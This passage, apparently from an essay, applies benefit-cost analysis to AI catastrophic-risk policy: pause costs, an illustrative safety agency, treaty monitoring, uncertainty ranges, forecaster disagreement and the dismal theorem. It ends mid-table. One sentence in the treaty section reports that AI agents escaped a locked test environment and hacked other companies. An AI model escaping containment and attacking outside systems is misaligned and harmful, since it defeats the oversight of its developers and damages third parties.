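| 60 days | 126 days | $404 billion | 5.4% | 54% |
| None: a full year's delay, for comparison | 365 days | $1,170 billion | 16% | More than all of it |

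If the risk is 10% over the decade instead of 1%, every share falls to a tenth of its value. People who expect AI to transform the economy often also think it very dangerous, so for them both the costs and the benefits are large.

Two months earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" means by a third, a year's delay repays its cost when AI adds one percentage point to growth. When AI adds ten points, the risk must be about 5% for the delay to repay its cost. Gould and Bostock doubt that the proposals would delay AI by anything close to a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days absurdly short and wants AI companies to stop altogether. Members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders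 have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Actually stopping AI development would cost far more than waiting. The only detailed monetary estimate seems to be in Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), written by a private investor worried about a portfolio of AI shares. In the model, an international agency enforces drastic limits in 2028 and 2029, and regulation then holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. AI companies lose revenue with a present value of about $112 trillion by 2040, and the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8%.

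If 5 billion lives are valued at $7,500 trillion, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points justifies a loss of $112 trillion. A cut that large is impossible if the risk is only 1%, and it would remove about a seventh of a 10% risk.

Most of the $112 trillion comes from losses after the pause. Before discounting, the yearly losses total about $543 trillion. The two pause years contribute less than $2 trillion of that, while 2039 and 2040 contribute more than half. The investor projects that without the pause, AI revenue would reach $200 trillion in 2040, well above the world's current annual output. Revenue is also a poor measure of loss because it includes the cost of running the data centres and leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary, and the estimate is best read as what a pause would cost if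 growth would otherwise be very fast.

Such a believer should also consider who loses the money, which a plain sum of dollars ignores. 80,000 Hours, which published the Kokotajlo interview, says the economy would still roughly double every year in Plan A. The people who give up output by waiting would be many times richer than people today, so an extra dollar would mean less to them.

Anthropic's own delay offers little evidence on cost. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day,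 so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because the benefits of AI are concrete and the danger is speculative. The paper replies that international law sets a different standard. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage, and cost-effective means the cheapest way to reach a given goal. A government that accepted this standard would still need a benefit-cost ratio to decide how much safety to aim for.

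### Cures that arrive late

A slowdown may also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 500,000 more people would die during a one-month delay, as many as the illustrative agency saves.

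The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using the example of a patient who needs heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient immediately, while waiting adds a small risk of death every day but may allow time to find a better surgeon. Suppose that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths and that only people alive today count. About 0.7% of them die each year, so a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Delay is much easier to justify if future generations also count, because extinction would prevent their lives but a later cure would not.

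The 500,000 figure is an upper estimate for several reasons. Many of the people a cure would save are old and would gain fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would lose. New drugs also need trials, and researchers would keep using existing models during a delay. Bostrom himself says the best delay could last decades if it became clear that ordinary medicine would soon slow ageing, since most people would then survive the wait.

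### The chance of adoption

Governments have so far shown little interest in a slowdown. According to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call for one, but Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty.

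The chance that governments create the agency doesn't change the agency's own benefit-cost ratio. If that chance is p, the expected benefit is p × $750 billion and the expected cost is p × $50 billion. The p cancels, so the ratio is 15 whether p is 90% or 1%.

The value of a campaign to create the agency depends on how much it raises the chance of adoption, because the campaign's money is gone even if governments refuse. Suppose a campaign costs $100 million and raises that chance by one percentage point. The agency's net gain is $700 billion, so the campaign is worth $7 billion in expectation, or 70 times its cost. Counting the agency's expected budget as part of the campaign's cost lowers the ratio to 12.5 ($7.5 billion ÷ $0.6 billion). Either way, the campaign's expected benefits exceed its costs if it raises the chance by more than about 1 in 7,000. To break even at a cost of $5 billion,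 the tools that the July letter asked for would have to make the agency about 0.7 percentage points more likely.

If the agency also lowers world output by 0.1%, its net loss is $470 billion. The same successful campaign then does $4.7 billion of expected harm, and a more persuasive one would do more. Campaigners therefore need to know whether the agency's benefits would exceed its costs before they estimate their chances of success.

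*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium once the expected harm from losing control of AI exceeds the expected benefit of winning the race. The paper points to signs that leaders' estimates of that harm are rising. In the illustration, a government weighs the chance of disaster against the military and economic advantage of being first. Most would probably race if the chance were 1%, but at 10% they could decide not to. A treaty therefore becomes easier to sign as its benefits grow, though possibly only after something has gone badly wrong. One warning has already had some effect. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. The company then paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*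 (2026).

Once an agency exists, the chance that it fails lowers its benefit-cost ratio, because taxpayers pay for it whether or not it works. If the agency had a one in three chance of working, its ratio would be 5 instead of 15, just as the chance of failure would have lowered the smallpox ratio.

### Outsiders and cheats

Countries that stay outside a treaty limit what it can achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other countries by offering security guarantees and access to AI to those that join and imposing economic sanctions on those that don't.

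Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates a longer first delay. In the model, a follower starts six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer new ideas reach the follower as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. Under a treaty, a country would have those 12 months to discover that the other is cheating and respond.

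The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret project would need to catch up, because both countries keep installing chips. After 24 months, catching up would take only 5.7 months. Earlier warning requires more intensive monitoring, and Gan assumes that each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from cooperating. In the main example, they reach that limit after 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement.

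Gan takes these inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and from assumptions about what each country values, so the months are illustrative. But the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, longer than any of them, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes or a way to stop the build-up of chips. The plan addresses the build-up by ensuring that new computing power can be destroyed if the deal breaks down, either through kill switches that the rival controls or by placing data centres in third countries. Gan's result also means that the illustrative agency's flat $5 billion a year is too simple, because monitoring costs should rise over time.

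According to the summary of the Kokotajlo interview, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. That holds only while frontier AI needs so many chips. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which make small clusters more dangerous. Inspectors would find this research harder to detect than a data centre.

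Checks inside companies have their own weaknesses. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't confirm the six-week delay. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard for a determined company to game. Amodei's answer is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. OpenAI has also agreed to this, though thezvi reports that the evaluators' access has so far fallen short of what was promised.

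### A treaty that makes things worse

Rules that slow only one country could raise the world's risk. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on danger and a delay before new models can assist research, much like Amodei's waiting period, both lower the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, they raise the chance of a catastrophe worldwide. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems but less safety knowledge. Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly and avoids much of this problem. Slowing the follower's research, or the flow of ideas to it, also gives the leader more time.

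A pause by everyone can backfire too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan weighs two effects. Each month of pause adds another month of danger from systems already running, and it adds safety knowledge that lowers the danger of everything that comes later. The pause reduces total risk only if

m × H > w,

where m is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, H is the danger still ahead, added up over time, and w is the danger this month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, m is about 0.086, which means that a month of research cuts later danger by about 8%. If there is a 40% chance of catastrophe ahead, H is about 0.5, and a pause helps as long as current systems carry less than roughly a 4% chance of disaster each month. If safety researchers stop work during the pause, m is zero and waiting only adds danger. A treaty that freezes AI development therefore needs to protect safety research,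 and the joint research project in the first table may matter more as part of a limit on development than as a separate proposal.

Scher and colleagues list further risks in their draft: inspections could leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and some paths to authoritarian rule would open. They still think the agreement is worth pursuing because they consider racing towards superintelligence even riskier. Someone less sure can include the chance that an agency adds risk when calculating the ratio. If the illustrative agency has an 80% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 20% chance of adding 1%, it removes 0.6% on average and its ratio falls from 15 to 9, while at even odds the expected benefit is zero.

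## How wide are the confidence intervals, and what do they leave out?

The illustrative AI agency's benefit-cost ratio of 15 assumes that the chance of a disaster over ten years is 1% and that the agency removes 1% of that chance. Nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten. An analyst can account for this uncertainty by using a range of values for each number and calculating the resulting range of ratios.

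The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer draws a level of risk and a reduction in that risk, each from its own probability distribution, and calculates the benefit-cost ratio. After 100,000 rounds, it sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. The 5,000th and 95,000th ratios mark the ends of a 90% range, and the middle one is the median.

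### The agency with ranges

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each input lies between 0.1% and 10%, with 1% in the middle. Suppose also that each spread is lognormal, which means bell-shaped on a scale where every step multiplies by ten. Two such spreads multiplied together give another lognormal, so this case can be worked out by hand:

- Each input's range runs one step either side of the middle. In a bell curve, 90% of the area lies within 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645 = 0.61 steps.
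- If the inputs are independent, their product has a standard deviation of √(0.61² + 0.61²) = 0.86 steps.
- The ratio's 90% range is 1.645 × 0.86 = 1.41 steps either side of 15. That is a factor of 26, so the range runs from about 0.6 to 390.
- A ratio of 1 is 1.18 steps below 15, or 1.37 standard deviations. About 9% of a bell curve lies below that point.
- The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here 1.98. The mean ratio is 15 × 7.1, or about 106.

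Writers in this field often call a range like the agency's a confidence interval, but strictly it is a credible interval, which describes what somebody believes. A pollster computes a confidence interval from a sample of voters and can narrow it by interviewing more of them. More rounds of simulation won't narrow the agency's range. They only make the computer's answer more exact. With 10,000 rounds, the simulated mean would typically miss 106 by about 7.

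The agency is as likely as not to achieve the median of 15. The mean of 106 is the figure to compare with the cost, because it averages what the money buys over everything the analyst thinks possible. The mean is also the right figure to use for the risk. An analyst with this spread has a mean risk of 2.7%, so putting "1%" into the formula understates the expected benefit.

The mean of 106 depends mostly on a few extreme rounds. Only 16% of rounds exceed it, and the top 5% supply 63% of the total benefit. A lognormal distribution produces a risk above 100% about once in 2,000 draws, but capping both inputs at 100% lowers the mean only to 104.

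| Version of the agency | Median ratio | 90% range | Mean ratio | Chance of a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 0.6 to 390 | 106 | 9% |
| Each input's range spans a factor of 1,000, capped at 100% | 15 | 0.1 to 1,800 | 590 | 18% |
| The agency removes less when the risk is higher (correlation of −0.5) | 15 | 1.5 to 150 | 40 | 3% |
| Its rules lower world output by 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.02 to 16 | 4.4 | 60% |
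| One chance in five that it adds risk instead | 8 | −57 to 310 | 64 | 27% |

Greater uncertainty about the inputs, as in the factor-of-1,000 version, produces a much higher mean and a higher chance of wasting the money. If the tails are fat enough, the mean can grow without limit.

Widening the inputs or correlating them addresses parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a formula. Model uncertainty is about the formula itself, which changes if lost growth is added to the cost or the agency can backfire. A simulation covers only the formula it uses, so every round of the original version assumes that the agency's rules cost the economy nothing. Giving equal weight to that version and the one with lost growth raises the chance of a ratio below 1 from 9% to about one in three.

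### Jones's ten million draws

Jones ran a simulation of this kind on the model of national spending on AI safety. Each of the 10 million rounds drew five inputs from uniform distributions, in which every value between two limits is equally likely:

- an extinction risk of 0% to 2%
- a removable share of that risk of 0% to 100%
- a fraction of the removable risk, from 0% to 99%, that a year's GDP would remove
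- a value of life of $5 million to $15 million
- 5 to 20 years until the danger arrives.

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was nearly always either zero (33.1% of rounds) or at least 1% of GDP (65.1%). Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4% and lowers the share of rounds with a zero budget to 15%.

A uniform distribution from 0% to 2% gives little weight to very small risks. Half of the draws are above 1%, 95% are above 0.1%, and only one in 200 is below 0.01%, where LeCun's estimate lies. If Jones had spread the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.01% and 2%, the median would have been 0.14%. At that risk, with the other inputs at their baseline values, the model's best budget is zero.

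The upper limit matters as much. No draw exceeds 2%, although the surveyed AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%. When Jones raised the limit to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of zeros fell to 12.8%. The 65.1% is therefore the share of Jones's chosen inputs that support spending at least 1% of GDP, and it would be the probability that such spending is right only for someone whose beliefs matched those limits.

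Like the model, the simulation counts several years of effect but only one year of cost. If it counted the cost of every year, the best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of draws from the same distributions, and in about half of draws when the risk can reach 10%. Running ten million rounds could not reveal this mismatch, because every round used the same formula.

### How far apart are the forecasters?

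The limits on the risk matter a lot, but informed people disagree about how large the risk is. In 2022, 169 people spent four months on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the organisers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

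The two groups differed even more about AI, especially at the near dates that matter most for a ten-year programme.

| Chance that AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* is the source of these figures. It converts the superforecasters' answers into money, and its author admits to not having checked the workings. The superforecasters put the risk of an AI disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. Removing 1% of that risk is worth $8.4 billion to the United States, at $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate. With the experts' estimate of 5%, the same proportional cut would be worth about $58 billion. If Americans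 paid $50 billion for it, the benefit-cost ratio would be 0.17 using the superforecasters' estimate and 1.2 using the experts'. Both ratios are on the low side because the calculation counts only the minimum death toll.

Even one group's forecasts are not quite consistent. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural dangers add up to 0.47%, but they gave 1% when asked about all causes at once. Using the 1% figure instead of 0.47% about doubles the estimated benefit.

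Track records don't settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on how fast AI will improve, but it is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

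The choice between mean and median also matters in surveys of AI researchers. In the survey that Jones cites, the mean answers were above 10%, higher than the medians, because a minority gave very high estimates. The extreme draws raise the agency's mean in the same way.

Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. An interval based only on the spread of experts' best guesses, or only on one expert's uncertainty, therefore leaves out about half the variance.

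By June 2026 the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). If the danger arrives with AGI, that is 24 years away and outside the 5 to 20 years that Jones allows. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit 24 years away is worth about 60% less than one ten years away. But the question asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the experts were predicting opinion as well as technology. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic found an error involving a question of this kind.

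In another round, the institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, both from any source and directly from AI. For many of the questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). These answers can help separate disagreements about how fast AI will improve from disagreements about how dangerous it would be.

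### A narrow range around an enormous ratio

Some published ranges are far narrower than this disagreement would suggest. Mike Sinn's self-published proposal for a "1% treaty" would move 1% of the world's military spending, $27.2 billion a year, into cheap clinical trials run as part of ordinary medical care. Sinn values the result at $84.8 quadrillion, more than 700 times the world's annual output, with a 95% range of $62.4 to $97.3 quadrillion. The top of that range is only 1.6 times the bottom, compared with more than 600 times for the agency.

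The arithmetic is in a companion paper by Sinn, *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*:

- About 6,650 diseases have no approved treatment, and 15 a year get their first. Clearing the queue would take 443 years, so the average wait is 222 years.
- Trials at $929 a patient would let 23.4 million people a year take part instead of 1.9 million, or 12.3 times as many. If discoveries rise in proportion, the average wait shrinks by 204 years.
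- Letting patients have new drugs straight after the first safety tests saves another 8.2 years, for a total of 212.
- Disease costs the world 2.88 billion years of healthy life annually, and Sinn assumes that research could eventually prevent 92.6% of this. Over 212 years that is 565 billion years.
- At $150,000 a year, they are worth $84.8 quadrillion.

Dividing by a cost of $476 billion gives a ratio of about 178,000.

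The intervals are narrow partly because of how the formula works. Sinn thinks trials could increase by a factor of 4.2 to 61.4, but a 4.2-fold increase would remove 76% of the wait and a 61.4-fold increase would remove 98%. A roughly fifteenfold range in the input therefore changes the output by only 22 percentage points.

The rest comes from assumptions that stay fixed in every round of the simulation. The queue consists of rare diseases, but the formula applies its waiting time to all diseases, including those that already have treatments, such as heart disease. The simulation also assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to trials, as if researchers picked drugs to test at random. Sinn argues that researchers have tested only 0.34% of plausible pairings of drug and disease, so good ones must remain. That is a fair point, but researchers tend to test the most promising pairings first.

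The costs are also discounted at 3% a year, but the benefits are not. Discounting both at 3% would leave less than a tenth of the $84.8 quadrillion, far outside the stated range, though the ratio would still be around 15,000. The ratio is so large because of the assumption about the queue. Sinn's sensitivity analysis ranks the time saved as the strongest influence on the result, but it covers only the simulation's inputs, and none of them represents the chance that the queue assumption is wrong.

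Sinn's paper unintentionally shows how much the choice of model matters, because Sinn values the 8.2 years from faster access in two ways. Counting deaths and the years each victim loses gives 7.9 billion years of healthy life. Multiplying the preventable 92.6% of the world's yearly disease burden by 8.2 gives 22 billion. The results differ by a factor of 2.8, which is more than the width of the range around the final total.

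The range is also too narrow by Sinn's own figures. The abstract describes it as a 95% interval, but the results table gives the same two numbers as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90%. The years of healthy life range from 361 to 877 billion, a factor of 2.4. Multiplying them by a price that Sinn also treats as uncertain should widen that to a factor of about 3, but the reported range spans a factor of only 1.6.

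The range also assumes the treaty is adopted. Sinn separately estimates the chance of adoption at 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. The wider plan is open to revision. *The Earth Optimization Prize*, a companion proposal, calls it "objectively terrible" and offers money to anyone who can propose a better one.

### Why the best-looking estimate disappoints

A funder who compares many such estimates and picks the highest will also tend to overestimate the return. Suppose ten programmes would each return 4 times their cost, the median for measures against natural disasters. An analyst estimates each ratio without bias, but with errors that can run to a factor of ten in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 33, but the programme it belongs to will still return only 4 times its cost.

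The highest benefit-cost estimate in a comparison will tend to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an estimate is more likely to rank first if its errors happened to be favourable. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The effect grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates, so it favours speculative programmes most.

Copenhagen Consensus (2025), a think tank that ranks policies by their returns, includes better care at births (a benefit-cost ratio of 87), secure land rights (21) and more skilled migration (20) among its twelve best. These may all be excellent policies, but if the think tank chose the twelve from a longer list by their ratios, the true ratios are probably somewhat lower on average, because choosing the highest estimates tends to favor overestimates. The difference should be smallest where trials have measured the effect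 directly.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical ratio for programmes of its type, and to move it further when the estimate is noisier. Suppose ratios for prevention programmes centre on 4, with nine in ten between 0.4 and 40, and a new estimate comes in at 400. If that estimate could also be off by a factor of ten either way, it deserves the same weight as the typical ratio, and the best guess is their geometric mean, √(4 × 400) = 40. If it could be off by a factor of 100, the best guess falls to about 10.

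The agency's ratio of 15 has an error of a factor of 26 in either direction, so the same method lowers it to about 6. Anyone who reasonably objects that flood walls and building codes are weak evidence about AI still needs some other estimate of what ratio is normal, because a funder who makes no adjustment is in effect assuming that a ratio of 10,000 is as common as a ratio of 1.

### When is it worth paying to know more?

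Better research can also shrink the error. It has value only if the answer could change what somebody does.

The original version of the agency has a mean benefit-cost ratio of 106, so a government that goes by the mean would build it. Knowing exactly how large the risk is and how much the agency would cut it would change that decision only in the 9% of cases where the ratio is below 1. In those cases, the government would save the amount by which costs exceed benefits. Averaged over all cases, that saving is about $2.1 billion, so a study of the risk and the cut would be worth at most that much.

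If the agency also lowers world output by 0.1%, the total cost is $1.22 trillion and the mean ratio is 4.4. The government would still build the agency, but the costs would exceed the benefits in 60% of cases. Perfect knowledge is now worth about $510 billion. No real study could provide that, but one that provided a hundredth of the value would be worth $5 billion, as much as the agency's budget for a year. Finding out only whether the 0.1% loss would happen is worth nothing to this government, because it would build the agency either way.

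Disagreement between forecasters is worth resolving for the same reason, if it leads to different decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, split into a group concerned about AI and a sceptical group. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the risk is spread evenly over the decades, that is about 2.9% per decade for the concerned group and 0.016% for the sceptics. If such a catastrophe kills as many people as the illustration assumes, the agency's benefit-cost ratio is 43 using the concerned group's estimate and 0.2 using the sceptics'.

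The participants worked together to find questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their beliefs the most. This is close to asking which facts are worth learning, although an ideal list would prioritise facts by how much they would change decisions rather than beliefs.

Waiting for the answer delays the agency's benefits. If those benefits accrue evenly over the decade, a year's delay in the original version gives up about $530 billion of expected net gain to obtain knowledge worth at most $2.1 billion. In the version with lost growth, a year's delay gives up about $410 billion and perfect knowledge is worth $510 billion, so a government could justify waiting a little over a year for a complete answer, and much less for a partial one.

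## Can a ratio guide the choice when the loss may be total?

The illustrative AI agency's mean benefit-cost ratio rose from 106 to 590 when the ranges around its inputs widened. If the distribution's tails are fat enough, the mean is infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this can happen with any catastrophe whose worst case nobody knows, and called the result the dismal theorem.

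### The dismal theorem

An extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor. Economists measure how much more with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much if the coefficient is 2 (2²) and sixteen times as much if it is 4 (2⁴).

Weitzman asked what people today would give up to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is the unit's average value across all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Futures of extreme poverty can count heavily in this average even if they are very unlikely.

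Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a given level shrinks eightfold each time the level halves. With a coefficient of 2, each halving adds 4/8, or half, as much as the one before, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 2. With a coefficient of 4, each halving adds 16/8, or twice, as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

In Weitzman's version, the total grows forever at any positive coefficient, given three conditions:

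- Consumption could fall towards zero, with no known floor.
- Risk aversion stays above some positive minimum as people get poorer.
- Analysts don't know how widely outcomes are spread, and must infer it from a limited number of observations without strong prior grounds for ruling out a very wide spread.

The third condition matters most. If growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that the total stays finite. When analysts must estimate the spread, the resulting curve has fatter tails. Far enough out, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the one before. More data moves the problem to more extreme outcomes but doesn't remove it, because samples rarely include extreme events.

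Putting a floor under consumption removes the infinity. Weitzman did this and tied the floor to the value of a life. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, valuing a life at 100 years' consumption implies a floor at 1% of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 years' consumption implies a floor at 0.1%. But the total still grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, so the choice of floor largely determines the answer. The agency's ratios are also finite because the loss is limited. The illustration fixes it at 5 billion deaths, valued at $1.5 million each, and doubling either number would double the ratio.

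William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who also works on climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives an example. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a killer asteroid will hit the Earth, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance is one in a number with a million zeros, but nobody behaves that way. If the loss is instead 8.4 billion lives at $1.5 million each, the $10 trillion is worth spending only when the chance exceeds about 1 in 1,260.

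Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in data on output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Among these disasters, the chance of a fall was roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of output that remained. With a third power, as in the eightfold example, Nordhaus wrote that the theorem would require a coefficient of at least 4, which is higher than people normally show.

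That is a little too reassuring. In the eightfold example a coefficient of 3 is already enough, because each step then adds as much as the one before. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the probability density, while the estimates measure the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is one higher. Among the worst disasters the estimated power was only about 2.4, and economists commonly use coefficients between 2 and 5. A country that collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive their aid, so these figures are weak evidence about a collapse everywhere at once.

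Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies, matters more for a benefit-cost ratio. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect the comparison between policies, however bad they are. Weitzman (2011) later expressed far more commitment to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The basic idea still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism. A ratio for a catastrophe depends on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be, which can't be determined from the data.

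### Two catastrophes at once

Even when the worst case is known, benefit-cost ratios can mislead if analysts calculate them for one danger at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show this with two catastrophes that are certain to strike at some future date unless prevented, each of which would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at that date. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

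| Prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People facing both dangers would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one of them, because −3 ÷ 0.6 is also −5. Each project therefore passes a benefit-cost test on its own, with a ratio of 40/35, or 1.14. But preventing both is worse than preventing one. Together the two projects are worth 60% of consumption, less than the 80% their separate values add up to. Once people have paid for the first, the second is worth only a third of what they have left, and it costs 35%.

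A project that fails on its own can also pass once other dangers are counted. If only one catastrophe threatened, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption and would fail if it cost 35%. If the second catastrophe also threatens, preventing the first is worth 40% and passes, because people expect to be poorer and a dollar saved for that future is worth more. But a project that fails even when the analyst has allowed for all the other dangers should never go ahead, in any combination of projects.

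Martin and Pindyck then applied rough numbers to seven real dangers. They expressed the cost of averting each danger as a permanent tax on consumption, and the benefit as the largest such tax people would accept to be rid of that danger while the other six remain.

| Danger | Cost | Benefit, risk aversion 2 | Prevent? | Benefit, risk aversion 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
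| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Each of the seven projects passes a benefit-cost test on its own, but society should not carry out all seven at either level of risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 2, preventing a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% at first. After society has paid for the five projects marked "yes", its value falls to 3.3%, less than its cost. Martin and Pindyck call several of the inputs speculative, so the table supports the method more than it supports neglecting the climate.

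How much paying for one programme affects the case for others depends on its cost. The illustrative agency would cost about 0.004% of world output a year, and Shulman and Thornley's package about 0.13% of American GDP, so neither would make people noticeably poorer. Spending Jones's 15.8% of GDP would, and so can many modest programmes together. If there were a great many identical dangers, and preventing each one cost 1.5% of consumption and was worth 2%, society should prevent only 17 of them, or 6 if risk aversion is 4.

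In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers make preventing a disaster more valuable because they leave survivors poorer, but dangers that could kill everyone make prevention less valuable, because people saved from one may die from another. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes cut the benefit of Matheny's asteroid defence by more than 99.9%. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of 1% of people as equivalent to losing at least 5% of consumption. This conversion can't represent a disaster that kills more than a fifth of humanity, since nobody can lose more than 100% of consumption.

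### The price of everyone's life

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, and multiplying it by billions of deaths stretches it in two ways.

One problem is that people can't pay more than they have. Take an American who consumes $56,000 a year and whose life counts as $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. If v is that value in years and q is the risk, then with a risk aversion of 2 the largest share of a year's consumption the person would give up to remove the risk is

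q × v / (1 + q × v).

| Risk removed | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
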